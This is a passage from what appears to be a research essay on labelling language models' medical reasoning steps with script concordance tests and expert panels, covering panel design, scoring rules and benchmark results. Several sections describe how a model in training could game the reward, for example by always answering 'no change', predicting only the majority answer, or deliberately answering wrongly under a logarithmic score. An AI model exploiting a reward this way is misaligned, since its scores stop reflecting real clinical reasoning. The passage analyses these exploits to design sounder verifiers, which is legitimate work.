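Step 1, which raises the possibility of an embolism, doesn't fit the format for that reason. Neither does a step that gathers data, such as asking about earlier clots. Steps that recall facts don't fit either. A reference book can confirm that recent surgery adds 1.5 points to the Wells score, so 15 doctors' opinions would add nothing. Step 5 doesn't fit because it ranks several diagnoses, and the question covers only one.

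### Rules for writing the questions

Fournier and colleagues recommend that writers work in pairs, since larger groups spend too long on wording. The writers recall recent patients whose problems allowed at least two diagnoses or plans. They list the reasonable options, then the information that would help them choose. Every hypothesis must be plausible, and every finding should either matter to the decision or be a believable distraction. As in key-feature problems, the question should depend on the vignette. Consecutive questions should concern different hypotheses, so that examinees don't add the findings together.

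The answers should also cover the whole scale. Wan describes one test on which a candidate could score 57.6% by answering 0 to everything, compared with only about 25% on a test with balanced answers. Step labels have a similar weakness because a model's chains tend to include findings that support its diagnosis. Questions taken from those chains would have too many +1 answers, and a step verifier could score well by approving every modest increase. Writers can correct this by adding questions about findings that count against the diagnosis or have no bearing on it.

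Many questions will prove unsuitable. Duggan and Charlin's colleagues at the University of Adelaide wrote 832 questions, judged 436 suitable for students and used 158. They rejected questions on which the experts all agreed, because those involved no uncertainty, and questions that split the panel into opposing groups. A developer should keep some of the unanimous questions, though, because a model that disagrees with all 15 doctors on a panel has probably made a mistake.

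### Choosing the panel

Panel members take the test alone, under the same conditions as the examinees, and their answers remain anonymous. Both guides set a minimum of 10 members for a reliable test and 15 for a high-stakes one, with little benefit beyond 20.

Those figures come from research on the reliability of examinees' total scores, in which errors on individual questions partly cancel out, but each step label is used on its own. If half of all suitable doctors would answer +1, the share who do so in a random panel of $n$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 15 members, that is 13 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 25% to 75%. Narrowing the range to 40% to 60% would take about 96 doctors. A panel of 15 is large enough to show that doctors disagree about a step, but too small to measure the extent of the disagreement.

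Even so, the panel would need a lot of time. Lubarsky and colleagues estimate that people can answer 60 to 90 questions in an hour. At that rate, three questions on each of 200 chains would take each doctor about seven to ten hours, or 100 to 150 hours in total for a panel of 15.

It is less clear who should be on the panel. Fournier and colleagues recommend doctors with broad experience of the field and advise against experts in a narrow part of it. But an orthopaedic surgeon and an emergency physician may each have good reason to judge step 4 differently, because the surgeon sees swollen legs after knee replacements every week, while the emergency physician sees more of the patients with clots in their legs. Wan cites research in which scoring keys from different hospitals and specialties agreed poorly. Developers should therefore publish who sat on the panel and keep each specialty's answers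 separate.

Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, measured how much seniority matters. They gave 30 questions on cardiology and emergency medicine to 75 doctors, whom they divided into residents, physicians with less experience and physicians with more. The dividing line was about five years after residency. They then scored 935 French medical students against random panels from each group. The students' median scores, out of 100, were:

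| Panel | 10 members | 15 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 68.4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Less experienced physicians | 67.7 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Experienced physicians | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

Students scored lower against more experienced panels at every panel size. Peyrony and colleagues considered the differences small enough to let junior doctors serve on panels for student examinations. The averages support that view, but individual scores changed more. When the experienced panel replaced the residents, most students' scores changed by between a loss of 11.5 points and a gain of 4.1. The researchers also drew each panel only once, so the low score of 62.5 may be partly due to chance.

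This comparison only weakly supports using residents to label a language model's steps. The examinees were students, and a strong model may reason better than a resident. Paying experienced doctors would be safer, at least until someone repeats the comparison with models as the examinees.

Experienced doctors can also be wrong. One of the Adelaide questions concerned a ventilation-perfusion scan, an alternative to CT for detecting pulmonary embolism, in a patient whose chest X-ray showed areas of collapsed lung. The panel split evenly over whether the X-ray made the scan more or less useful. Duggan and Charlin later found that some of the experts did not know that such an X-ray makes the scan less accurate. In a study that Wan cites, 15 emergency consultants judged the strength of findings whose likelihood ratios had been published. Their average judgment differed significantly from the published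 figure 73.3% of the time and was in the wrong direction 13.3% of the time.

A split vote can reflect a real difference of opinion or a gap in some doctors' knowledge. Custers (2018) complains in *The script concordance test* that panel members never have to explain their answers. Asking each member for a one-sentence reason would let a reviewer tell the two apart. Questions with a published answer should be checked against the literature before they go to the panel.

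### The neglected rivals

Custers has a more serious objection, which is that the SCT encourages a mistake psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. The examinee sees one diagnosis and one finding, and may forget that the finding also bears on other diagnoses.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of patients like this woman who have an embolism also have a swollen, tender leg. A doctor might answer +2 on that basis alone, because the question doesn't prompt them to consider how often patients without an embolism have such a leg. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, and many people have a swollen, tender leg ten days after a knee replacement. If the second figure is 60%, the ratio is only 1.33, and a 40% probability of embolism rises to 47%. If it is 10%, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 84%.

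The usual instructions make matters worse by telling candidates to treat other diagnoses as excluded. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* (van den Broek, van Asperen and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a toddler who has been crying for two days. The proposed diagnosis is constipation, and the new finding is that he keeps tugging at his right ear. Under the usual instructions, this finding doesn't change the likelihood of constipation, but a doctor would now suspect an ear infection and think constipation less likely.

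Van den Broek and colleagues randomly assigned 59 final-year students to either the usual instructions or new instructions to consider their whole differential diagnosis. Each version had its own panel of nine general practitioners. Under the new instructions, the share of "no influence" answers fell from 40.2% to 23.3%. Average scores barely changed, but reliability (Cronbach's alpha) fell from 0.66 to 0.39, so they did not recommend the change.

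That result is stronger evidence against vague instructions than against considering rival diagnoses. The researchers didn't know which other diagnoses each student had in mind, so two students could have been answering different questions. Listing the rival diagnoses on the form and having the doctor rate them all would fix this, as Mehandru and colleagues did with up to five at a time. In the leg example, the list would be pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack, collapsed lung and "something else".

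A full list also lets developers check the ratings for consistency. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so a doctor who marks all five as more likely has made an error. A +1 for embolism and 0 for everything else may be fine, since four small decreases could each round to zero. But a full list requires five ratings for every finding. Developers on a budget could save it for findings that, like this one, also have an innocent explanation.

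### Whether models can write the questions or replace the panel

Language models can already produce usable drafts. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Script Concordance Test in Medical Education*, Kıyak and Emekli (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet each write 15 questions about abdominal pain. Sixteen radiologists, nine of them residents, answered the questions without knowing which model had written them. Their answers had an acceptable spread on 11 of GPT-4's questions and 8 of Claude's. Both models are now very old, and a gap of three questions is weak evidence of which was better. The radiologists' main criticism was that the cases weren't difficult enough for experts.

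Replacing the panel is a much bigger step. Hudon (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, reports a test that ran without human experts. ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 questions on heart and lung problems for 25 second-year medical students in Montreal. Six simulated experts then supplied the scoring key: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each once with the students' course materials and once without. The students' answers had an average correlation of 0.64 with those of the simulated experts that had the materials, and 0.41 with those of the experts that did not.

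The correlations don't support Hudon's conclusion that models with course materials can reliably simulate expert reasoning. The students had studied the same material that the models received, so they would agree more even if the material were wrong. Second-year students are also a poor standard for expertise. SCT scores should rise with training, so a good panel should disagree with beginners fairly often. Hudon acknowledges that the study could not establish expert-level judgment without a human panel.

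The questions had faults too. Some presented facts from the vignette as if they were new. Every student earned full marks on four of the 32, and those four all concerned the value of taking a history or ordering a chest X-ray. A human editor would probably have caught these faults.

Agreement among the models would not have settled the matter either, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model answer each question in a large set of medical exam questions eight times. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time. On a harder, expert-level set, unanimous answers were wrong 79% of the time. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but its eight answers would still not be independent.

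Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

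These tests have correct answers. On a contested step, the developer also needs to know how far the experts disagree, so a simulated panel could match their most common answer and still fail. The evidence that simulated panels can reproduce this disagreement is poor. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* compares older models with 24 pathology experts who had rated 180 questions. The experts reached agreement on 78.3% of the questions, while every simulated panel reached agreement on more, up to 100%. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models ranked proposals in roughly the same order as an international panel. But the models consistently rated proposals too favourably and could not reliably distinguish those the experts had endorsed from those they had disputed.

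Results for breast cancer are somewhat more encouraging. In *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, the models' first choice matched the expert panel's 54% to 64% of the time. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers counted the top two choices and left out questions with only two options. Models may be better at listing the defensible answers than at predicting how many doctors prefer each one.

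To test whether a simulated panel can replace doctors, a developer can have 30 doctors answer a sample of the questions, then split them at random into two panels of 15. If the simulated panel's spread of answers is as close to each human panel's as the human panels' are to each other, the simulated panel could reasonably replace doctors on similar questions. Until a simulated panel passes, models can draft the questions and answer them first to expose ambiguous wording, but doctors should supply the panel's answers.

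## Turning panel votes into labels

Suppose 15 doctors have answered the question about the swollen leg. None chose −2, one chose −1, four chose 0, eight chose +1 and two chose +2. The developer needs a rule for turning these votes into a label. Most SCT examiners use the same rule, but it has faults that a language model could exploit far more thoroughly than a student.

### The aggregate rule

Under aggregate scoring, the modal answer (the one that most panel members chose) earns one point, and any other answer earns a fraction of a point. If $n_i$ panel members chose answer $i$ and $n_{\text{mode}}$ chose the modal answer, the credit for answer $i$ is

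$$c_i = \frac{n_i}{n_{\text{mode}}}$$

For the swollen leg, the modal answer has eight votes:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Step 4 of the model's chain is that the leg makes an embolism more likely. This corresponds to a rating of +1, so the step earns full credit. If the step were instead that the leg is irrelevant, it would earn half credit. An examinee's test score is their average credit as a percentage.

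Lubarsky and colleagues' 2013 guide defends the rule by treating the most common answer as the best available standard and the other answers as differences of interpretation that may still have clinical value. Examiners still use the rule. *Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT)* (Gudorf, Heidrich and colleagues, 2025) used it to score final-year students in Bochum on epilepsy and stroke.

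### Full credit for opposite answers

The rule works tolerably well when the votes cluster around one answer. But suppose 15 doctors split over the Adelaide question about the chest X-ray and the ventilation-perfusion scan, with six votes for −1, three for 0 and six for +1. Both −1 and +1 are modal answers, so each earns $6/6 = 1$, and 0 earns 0.5. A model could write in one chain that the X-ray makes the scan more useful and in the next that it makes the scan less useful, and get full marks both times, even though one of those answers is a mistake.

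Credit also depends on how the other doctors voted. On the leg question, an answer chosen by four of the 15 doctors earns half a point because eight doctors agreed on a different answer. If the panel had split 3, 4, 4, 4, 0, an answer with four votes would earn a full point. The less the doctors agree, the easier it is to earn points. Someone who guesses at random can expect 0.2 points on a unanimous question, 0.375 on the leg question, 0.5 on the X-ray question and a full point if the panel splits evenly five ways.

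Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, scores, object that aggregate scoring builds logical inconsistencies into the key. They conclude that nobody should recommend it, partly for this reason and partly because of a flaw in the scale. (They also think that researchers have measured the reliability of SCT scores too narrowly.)

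Test makers usually delete questions that badly split the panel. In their guide, Lubarsky and colleagues treat an even spread of votes as a sign of ambiguity. Fournier and colleagues call wide disagreement noise, and Gudorf and colleagues excluded questions whose answers did not cluster around the most common one. Deletion is reasonable in an examination, where another question can replace the deleted one. But if a developer deletes the label for a contested step in a chain of reasoning, the step remains and the model gets no guidance on it.

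### Why the middle of the scale pays

Lineberry and colleagues' other main objection is that answers at the ends of the scale get less credit on average than answers near the middle. Panel votes usually fall on the modal answer and its neighbours, so an answer of 0 tends to get partial credit when the modal answer is −1 or +1, while an answer of +2 tends to get it only when the modal answer is +1.

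For example, suppose that each of the five answers is modal equally often, and that the modal answer earns 1 point, an answer one place away earns 0.5, an answer two places away earns 0.1 and anything further away earns nothing. Without reading any cases, someone who always answers +2 will average 0.32 and someone who always answers 0 will average 0.44.

The way examiners select questions widens the gap. They tend to drop questions on which the panel agrees, and Fournier and colleagues note that questions with mostly −2 or +2 answers are often the ones with a clear answer. In the questions that remain, the panel's most common answer is less often at either end of the scale. A candidate who often chooses the ends therefore loses marks for that habit, regardless of medical knowledge. The same would happen to a language model that used the ends of the scale more than doctors do.

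Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed a kidney-medicine test that Bland, Kreiter and Gordon (2005) had given to 85 examinees in *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods*. They found that examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the actual examinees.

That test had a panel of only eight, so in 2018 Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of at least 15. One was the radiation oncology test from Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*. The researchers calculated what an examinee would score by always answering 0, and simulated 100 sets of random answers for comparison:

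| Test | Random answers | Always 0 | Average examinee | Always 0, in standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 35.8 | 52.2 | 59.3 | 0.7 |
| Neurology | 35.9 | 53.2 | 67.9 | 1.7 |
| General surgery | 42.6 | 51.7 | 68.1 | 2.2 |

The 70 medical students (clerks) who took the radiation oncology test averaged 51.6, slightly less than they would have scored by answering 0 throughout. Examiners commonly set the pass mark two standard deviations below the average. By that standard, someone who always answered 0 would pass two of the three tests.

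No real examinee seems to have answered 0 to every question. Between 21% and 31% of answers were 0, and students chose 0 about as often as the experts did. Custers thinks students are more likely to answer the questions they are sure of and put 0 for the rest. They would score well above someone who always answers 0, and the examiner could not easily detect the strategy.

Training a model against this rule would be riskier than using it to examine a student, who takes the test once or twice and gets little feedback. A model in training gets a reward after every attempt, and if "this finding does not change the picture" earns half a point on average, the model may learn to write it whenever the case is difficult. Reports of a verifier's score should therefore include what each constant answer would have scored on the same questions.

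### Fewer questions with a modal answer of 0

As a remedy, Lubarsky and colleagues propose limiting the number of questions whose modal answer is 0. The original 90-question version of the radiation oncology test had 22 such questions, which they removed one at a time. When six were left, an examinee who always answered 0 would have scored just over two standard deviations below the average examinee. The test remained reliable, with Cronbach's alpha falling only from 0.90 to 0.87. They suggest keeping these questions below 10% of a test, but warn that this figure comes from a single dataset.

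The published scores overstate the remedy's effect. The always-0 score falls from 52.2 to 34.4, but the team seems to have kept dividing by 90 after removing 16 questions. Dividing by the remaining 74 gives about 42, compared with about 63 for the average examinee. The strategy would still fail, because its score is the same number of standard deviations below the average with either divisor.

Examiners already discard about a quarter of their questions for other reasons, and also discarding those whose modal answer is 0 leaves gaps in the topics covered. Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that these questions also test something valuable, whether a doctor can tell relevant findings from irrelevant ones. Losing them is serious for step labels, because a model that treats every detail of a case as significant is reasoning badly, and these questions are the best way to catch that error.

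Custers doubts that the remedy would last. If examiners use the test repeatedly, students will notice that 0 is rarely the best answer and start avoiding it. This would worsen another problem, because 0 is seldom strictly correct once a doctor considers the rival diagnoses. A model in training would probably learn the pattern much sooner than students.

The same reply applies to a fix for the opposite habit. Lubarsky and colleagues cite research in which examinees gained by avoiding −2 and +2, until the researchers made one of those the modal answer on half of the questions. Any fixed mix of modal answers gives a model a non-medical pattern to learn. Balancing the mix helps, but the calculation with equally common modal answers showed that answering 0 still has an advantage, so the scoring rule itself has to change.

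### Popularity and correctness

Custers considers the standard a bigger problem than the gaming strategies. In his view, giving the most credit to the most popular answer is a mild form of the fallacy that a claim is true because many people believe it. The panel also gives no reasons, so an examinee who sides with a minority never learns why they lost marks.

He agrees with the inventors of the SCT that a clinical judgment should be defensible and that several judgments may be, but he objects to ranking the defensible answers by votes. Two of the 15 doctors thought that the swollen leg made an embolism much more likely, and the rule gives their answer a quarter of a point. The votes don't show that their view is a quarter as good as the majority's. The two may have made a mistake, or they may see more leg clots than the rest of the panel.

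This objection seems right, but the votes are still useful. When no published study can settle a question, the judgment of 15 experienced doctors is good evidence about which answers are reasonable, though weaker evidence about which is best. Custers would allow SCTs in teaching, where a comparison with experts can start a discussion, but not in examinations that decide a student's future. Training a model is more like an examination, because each fraction of a point pushes the model towards the popular answer.

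Majority labels also make it hard to tell good reasoning from bad when doctors disagree. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a coin toss in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. On yes-or-no questions where 60% of doctors give the majority answer, another doctor from the same population will match it about 60% of the time, and a coin toss will match it 50% of the time. On questions where 90% of doctors agree, the doctor would match the majority about 90% of the time and the coin toss still 50%.

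A test of the idea used chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, with three other radiologists as examinees. The three matched the five 95% of the time on average when all five agreed, but the figure fell to 63% when the five split three to two. On one task, spotting medical devices such as tubes, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 trailed the three radiologists by more than 22 points where the five agreed, but came out slightly ahead where the five split three to two. A single average over both kinds of X-ray would hide the models' large weakness on those where the five agreed.

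Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which is easy if the developer has kept the votes. They also point out that an adjudicator who settles a disagreement between two doctors only adds one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. This applies to the answer key that Mehandru and colleagues made with a third emergency physician.

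### Other ways to score the same votes

Medical educators have tried several alternatives to aggregate scoring. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) compared five scoring rules on one test about acute abdominal pain, taken by 56 students and scored against a panel of 16 surgeons.

The simplest rule gives one point for the modal answer and nothing for any other (single best answer). Another rule takes away a quarter of a point for each place between the examinee's answer and the modal answer:

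$$c_i = 1 - \frac{|i - i_{\text{mode}}|}{4}$$

A variant measures the distance from the panel's mean answer instead, which is +0.73 for the swollen leg. The fifth rule averages the aggregate credit and the credit for distance from the mode. The credits for the leg question would be as follows, with Goos and colleagues' alphas in the last column:

| Rule | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
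| Aggregate | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Single best answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Distance from mode | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Distance from mean | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Average of aggregate and distance from mode | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The distance rules were slightly more reliable, although differences this small mean little with 56 students. They are also intuitive, because a doctor who says +2 is closer to the majority than one who says −2. Goos and colleagues still lean towards aggregate scoring for reasons of content.

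For step labels, a worse defect of the distance rules is that they give even more credit for answering 0. No answer is more than two places from 0, so an examinee who always answers 0 gets at least half a point on every question when the rule uses the modal answer. With the mix of modal answers in the radiation oncology test, that examinee would score 77, which is high for someone who ignores every case. The 77 is not directly comparable with the earlier 52.2, because real examinees would also score higher under this rule.

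These rules don't help with the split over the X-ray either. Single best answer cannot score a question with two modal answers, and Goos and colleagues left such questions out. Distance from the mode has the same problem. The mean of six votes for −1, three for 0 and six for +1 is 0, so distance from the mean gives full credit to the answer the fewest doctors chose.

Another option is to shorten the scale to "less likely", "no change" and "more likely". *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist examinations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale because the five-point one invites misunderstanding. Custers similarly says that choosing between neighbouring answers is often a matter of gut feeling. On a three-point scale, the leg question has one vote for "less likely", four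 for "no change" and ten for "more likely", which is a clearer verdict than eight votes out of 15.

Shortening the scale seems to make little difference to examination results. Bland and colleagues found that single-best-answer scoring on three points gave similar results to aggregate scoring on five. But a shorter scale makes guessing easier. In Lubarsky and colleagues' simulation, random answers scored between 43.7 and 53.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 35.8 to 42.6 on a five-point scale. The middle answer on a three-point scale also still has a neighbour on each side.

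Some examiners use the direction of the votes only to decide which questions to keep. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test in which applicants rate how appropriate responses to a situation are. The test makers kept a question only if at least 70% of their experts put the answer on the same side of the scale, and 176 of 588 questions failed. The swollen leg question would narrowly fail, because ten of its 15 votes, or 67%, were on the positive side.

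A developer can collect votes on a five-point scale and merge them into three points later, but cannot recover five-point votes from three-point ones. Each of these rules loses information in the same way, so it is better to store the votes themselves.

### Soft labels and proper scoring rules

A soft label keeps the whole distribution of expert judgments. For the swollen leg, the five answers' shares of the vote are 0, 0.07, 0.27, 0.53 and 0.13. The verifier therefore outputs a probability for each answer rather than a single answer, and the developer compares those probabilities with the panel's votes.

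The comparison needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

Aggregate scoring is not strictly proper, and it fails in a predictable direction. Suppose a verifier knows the panel's distribution exactly and picks its answers at random in those proportions. Its average credit on the leg question is

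$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{15}\times\frac{n_i}{8} = \frac{0+1+16+64+4}{120} \approx 0.71$$

A verifier that always gives the panel's most common answer scores 1, so the rule trains it to give that answer every time and to hide disagreement among doctors. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a model to state probabilities with its decisions, finds the same fault in rewarding a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. The expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so the reward trains the model's choice of answer but not the probabilities it states.

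The 15 doctors would average 0.71 on this question if scored against their own panel. This helps explain why experts don't get full marks on these tests. In Bochum, experts averaged 81.75. A model can beat that average by predicting the most popular answer, without reasoning better than any of the doctors.

The Brier score is a common strictly proper alternative. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the verifier gives to answer $j$, and let $o_j$ be 1 for the answer that a particular doctor chose and 0 for the others. The loss is $\sum_j (q_j - o_j)^2$, and lower is better. As *Scoring Rules*, an online chapter on forecasting, explains, the squares penalise a forecaster for pushing a prediction all the way to 0 or 1. If $p_j$ is the panel's share of votes for answer $j$, the average loss across the panel is

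$$L = \sum_j (q_j-p_j)^2 + 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The verifier controls only the first sum, which is zero when its probabilities match the panel's. The rest measures how divided the doctors are. On the leg question:

| Verifier's report | Average aggregate credit (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's distribution | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 20% for each answer | 0.38 | 0.80 |
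| Certainty in +1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Certainty in 0 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

For the first two reports, the middle column assumes that the verifier picks an answer at random in the stated proportions. The Brier score reverses the order of the honest and confident reports, and even ranks reporting complete ignorance above reporting certainty in the modal answer. On the X-ray question, reporting the six-three-six split gives a loss of 0.64, while certainty in either popular answer gives 1.2, so contradictory claims no longer both earn full marks.

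Always answering 0 no longer scores well, but a verifier could still gain credit without using the case by always reporting the average distribution of votes across all questions. The developer should calculate the loss for that constant report and credit the verifier only for doing better.

The plain Brier score also ignores the order of the scale. On the leg question, certainty in +2 has a loss of 1.73 and certainty in −2 has a loss of 2, although the first is a modest exaggeration and the second gets the direction wrong. The ranked probability score accounts for order by comparing running totals (the probability of −2, then of −1 or lower, and so on up the scale). It gives losses of 1.27 and 2.73 for those two reports and 0.40 for the panel's own distribution. Because it accounts for order and is also strictly proper, it suits five-point answers better.

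The logarithmic score, another popular choice, penalizes the verifier according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the doctor's answer. This is risky with small panels. None of the 15 doctors chose −2 for the leg, but if 18% of all suitable doctors would choose it, a panel of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20. If the verifier learned to give −2 a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite as soon as one new doctor chose it.

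*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a further problem: when developers add the logarithmic score to a mark for correctness, a model can gain by giving a bad answer on purpose. Suppose the model reports its true chance $p$ of being right. An answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.30, while a certainly wrong answer, to which the model gives a 0% chance, gets 0. With a Brier penalty instead, the expected reward is $p^2$, which always rises as the model becomes more accurate.

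Proper scoring rewards a verifier for predicting what doctors think, and doctors can all be wrong together, so it doesn't answer Custers's objection. But a soft label doesn't present the majority view as the truth, and it lets a developer treat a step that 14 doctors support differently from one that eight support. The label is still only as good as the votes, and some of the disagreement among them doesn't come from medical uncertainty.

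### Why the doctors disagreed

As the X-ray question showed, a split vote can come from a mistake as well as from real uncertainty. It can also come from a vague question that doctors interpret differently. A soft label should keep only the disagreement due to real uncertainty, but a table of votes doesn't show why the doctors disagreed.

Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) studied the reasoning behind one panel's answers in *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*. Ten gastroenterologists in Argentina had set the scoring key for an existing test. Nine months later they answered 15 of the cases again, explained their reasoning and looked at the reasons other experts had given. Their new answers matched their old ones poorly, with a weighted kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So part of the spread in a panel's votes may come from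 doctors who would answer differently on another day. A soft label based on a single round of votes would count that inconsistency as disagreement between doctors.

Many of the questions were also unclear. In 20% of the 150 answers, the expert would not normally have considered the proposed action, and in 36% they would have collected more information first. Even when experts agreed on the effect of a finding, they usually disagreed about how suitable the action was before that finding. Some answers depended on what was available where the doctor worked. A developer can remove much of this disagreement by stating the care setting, the available tests and a starting probability in the vignette.

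Written reasons help to identify mistakes. In *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) asked 16 experienced physiotherapists to justify each of their answers to 21 questions. Of the 336 answers, 37 were inconsistent with the reason given or had a reason too incomplete to judge. The evidence was strong for only six of these and weak for 20. A statistical check for unusual answers flagged 11, but only three of them were among the 37, and none were among the six strong cases.

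The statistics still showed that one expert's answers differed markedly from everyone else's. Reading that expert's reasons for consistency had revealed no problem, because the reasons fitted the answers. Two researchers then independently checked five of the answers against the literature, and both judged all five to be wrong. Perdrix and colleagues conclude that panels need both the statistical check and the reading of reasons, although their sample was small and unusually uniform.

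Perdrix and colleagues' results are also a reason not to delete outliers automatically, since eight of the 11 answers their statistical check flagged had consistent reasons. Lubarsky and colleagues note in their guide that removing answers more than two places from the mode makes no significant difference to a test's reliability if the panel has more than 15 members. But removing an answer can matter for an individual label, because the outlier may be the only doctor who knows the relevant fact.

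Some questions need a second round. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, offers a tested procedure. Four annotators labelled 500 items, wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label and could answer "I don't know". They then judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, adds that the second round came two months later and that the annotators worked blind. The delay lets researchers measure how consistent each person is, as well as how far people differ.

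A clinical panel could work in the same way. The doctors answer alone and give a reason. Some weeks later, they answer the divided questions again, then read the other reasons without names or vote counts, and may change their answers. The pattern of changes helps the developer decide what to do:

| Cause of the split | Written reasons | Second round | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | Facts are correct, but doctors weigh them differently | Most keep their answers | Keep the spread of votes |
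| Error | A fact is false, or the reason doesn't fit the number | The doctor often corrects the answer | Check the literature, then correct or remove the vote |
| Vague question | Doctors assume different settings, starting points or meanings | Answers move together after rewording | Rewrite the question and ask again |

Suppose the one doctor who chose −1 for the swollen leg wrote, "Swelling is normal after a knee replacement." That is a reason to choose 0, because it makes the finding uninformative without making an embolism less likely. If the doctor agrees and changes the vote, the share for 0 rises from 27% to 33% and no negative votes remain. If one of the two doctors who chose +2 wrote, "With this leg, she almost certainly has a clot," that doctor may have been rating the final probability instead of the change, so the developer should clarify the scale. The label should keep the remaining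 split, because the doctors really do disagree about whether the operation explains the swelling.

Panelists who change their answers were not necessarily wrong the first time. The gastroenterologists in Argentina switched answers 20% of the time after reading other experts' reasons, but on average they found those reasons only moderately compelling. Some may have deferred to a confident colleague. The developer should keep both rounds of votes and overrule a first answer only when the doctor misread the question or gave a reason that contains a checkable error.

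## What script concordance tests show about language models

Language models score much lower on script concordance tests than on ordinary medical exams. The researchers who found this attribute it to overconfidence, meaning that a model changes its estimate too much when given one new finding. They may be right, but aggregate scoring gives less credit for extreme answers, so the scoring rule could account for part of the shortfall. Developers need to know how much, because a model that misjudges evidence needs different training from one that judges it well but exaggerates on a five-point scale.

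### Ten models, 750 questions

Liam McCoy, Rajiv Swamy and colleagues published the main benchmark in 2025. They gathered 750 questions from ten sets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the sets had never been public, so the models probably had not seen those questions in training. The answer key for each set came from an expert panel. The team compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully trained) physicians.

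The first version, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), covered four models from 2024. GPT-4o came first with 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). For the version in the journal *NEJM AI*, the team tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of that paper for clinicians, lists five of the scores:

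| Model | Released | Score | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 63.9% | 1.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 58.2% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 55.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 | 52.1% | 1.4 |

Models matched or beat the medical students on several of the ten sets, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings. None of these models is current, so the table shows only how models performed in 2024 and early 2025.

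Doctors don't get 100% on these tests either, so a score of 67.8% is better than it looks. The experts in Bochum averaged 81.75. The scores at the bottom of the table are little evidence of clinical reasoning, because a person might get them without reading the cases. On the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed, someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored between 51.7 and 53.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1, though on different questions, and nothing suggests that it answered 0 throughout.

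The 1,563 people took different sets of questions, which probably varied in difficulty, so a model's average over all ten sets isn't comparable with the average of the residents who took some of them. A fair comparison uses a single set. Even then, the attendings may have a small advantage, because if any of them also sat on the panel, their own votes count towards their scores. On the swollen-leg question, the 15 doctors average 0.71 when the key includes each doctor's own vote and 0.65 when it leaves that vote out, a difference larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

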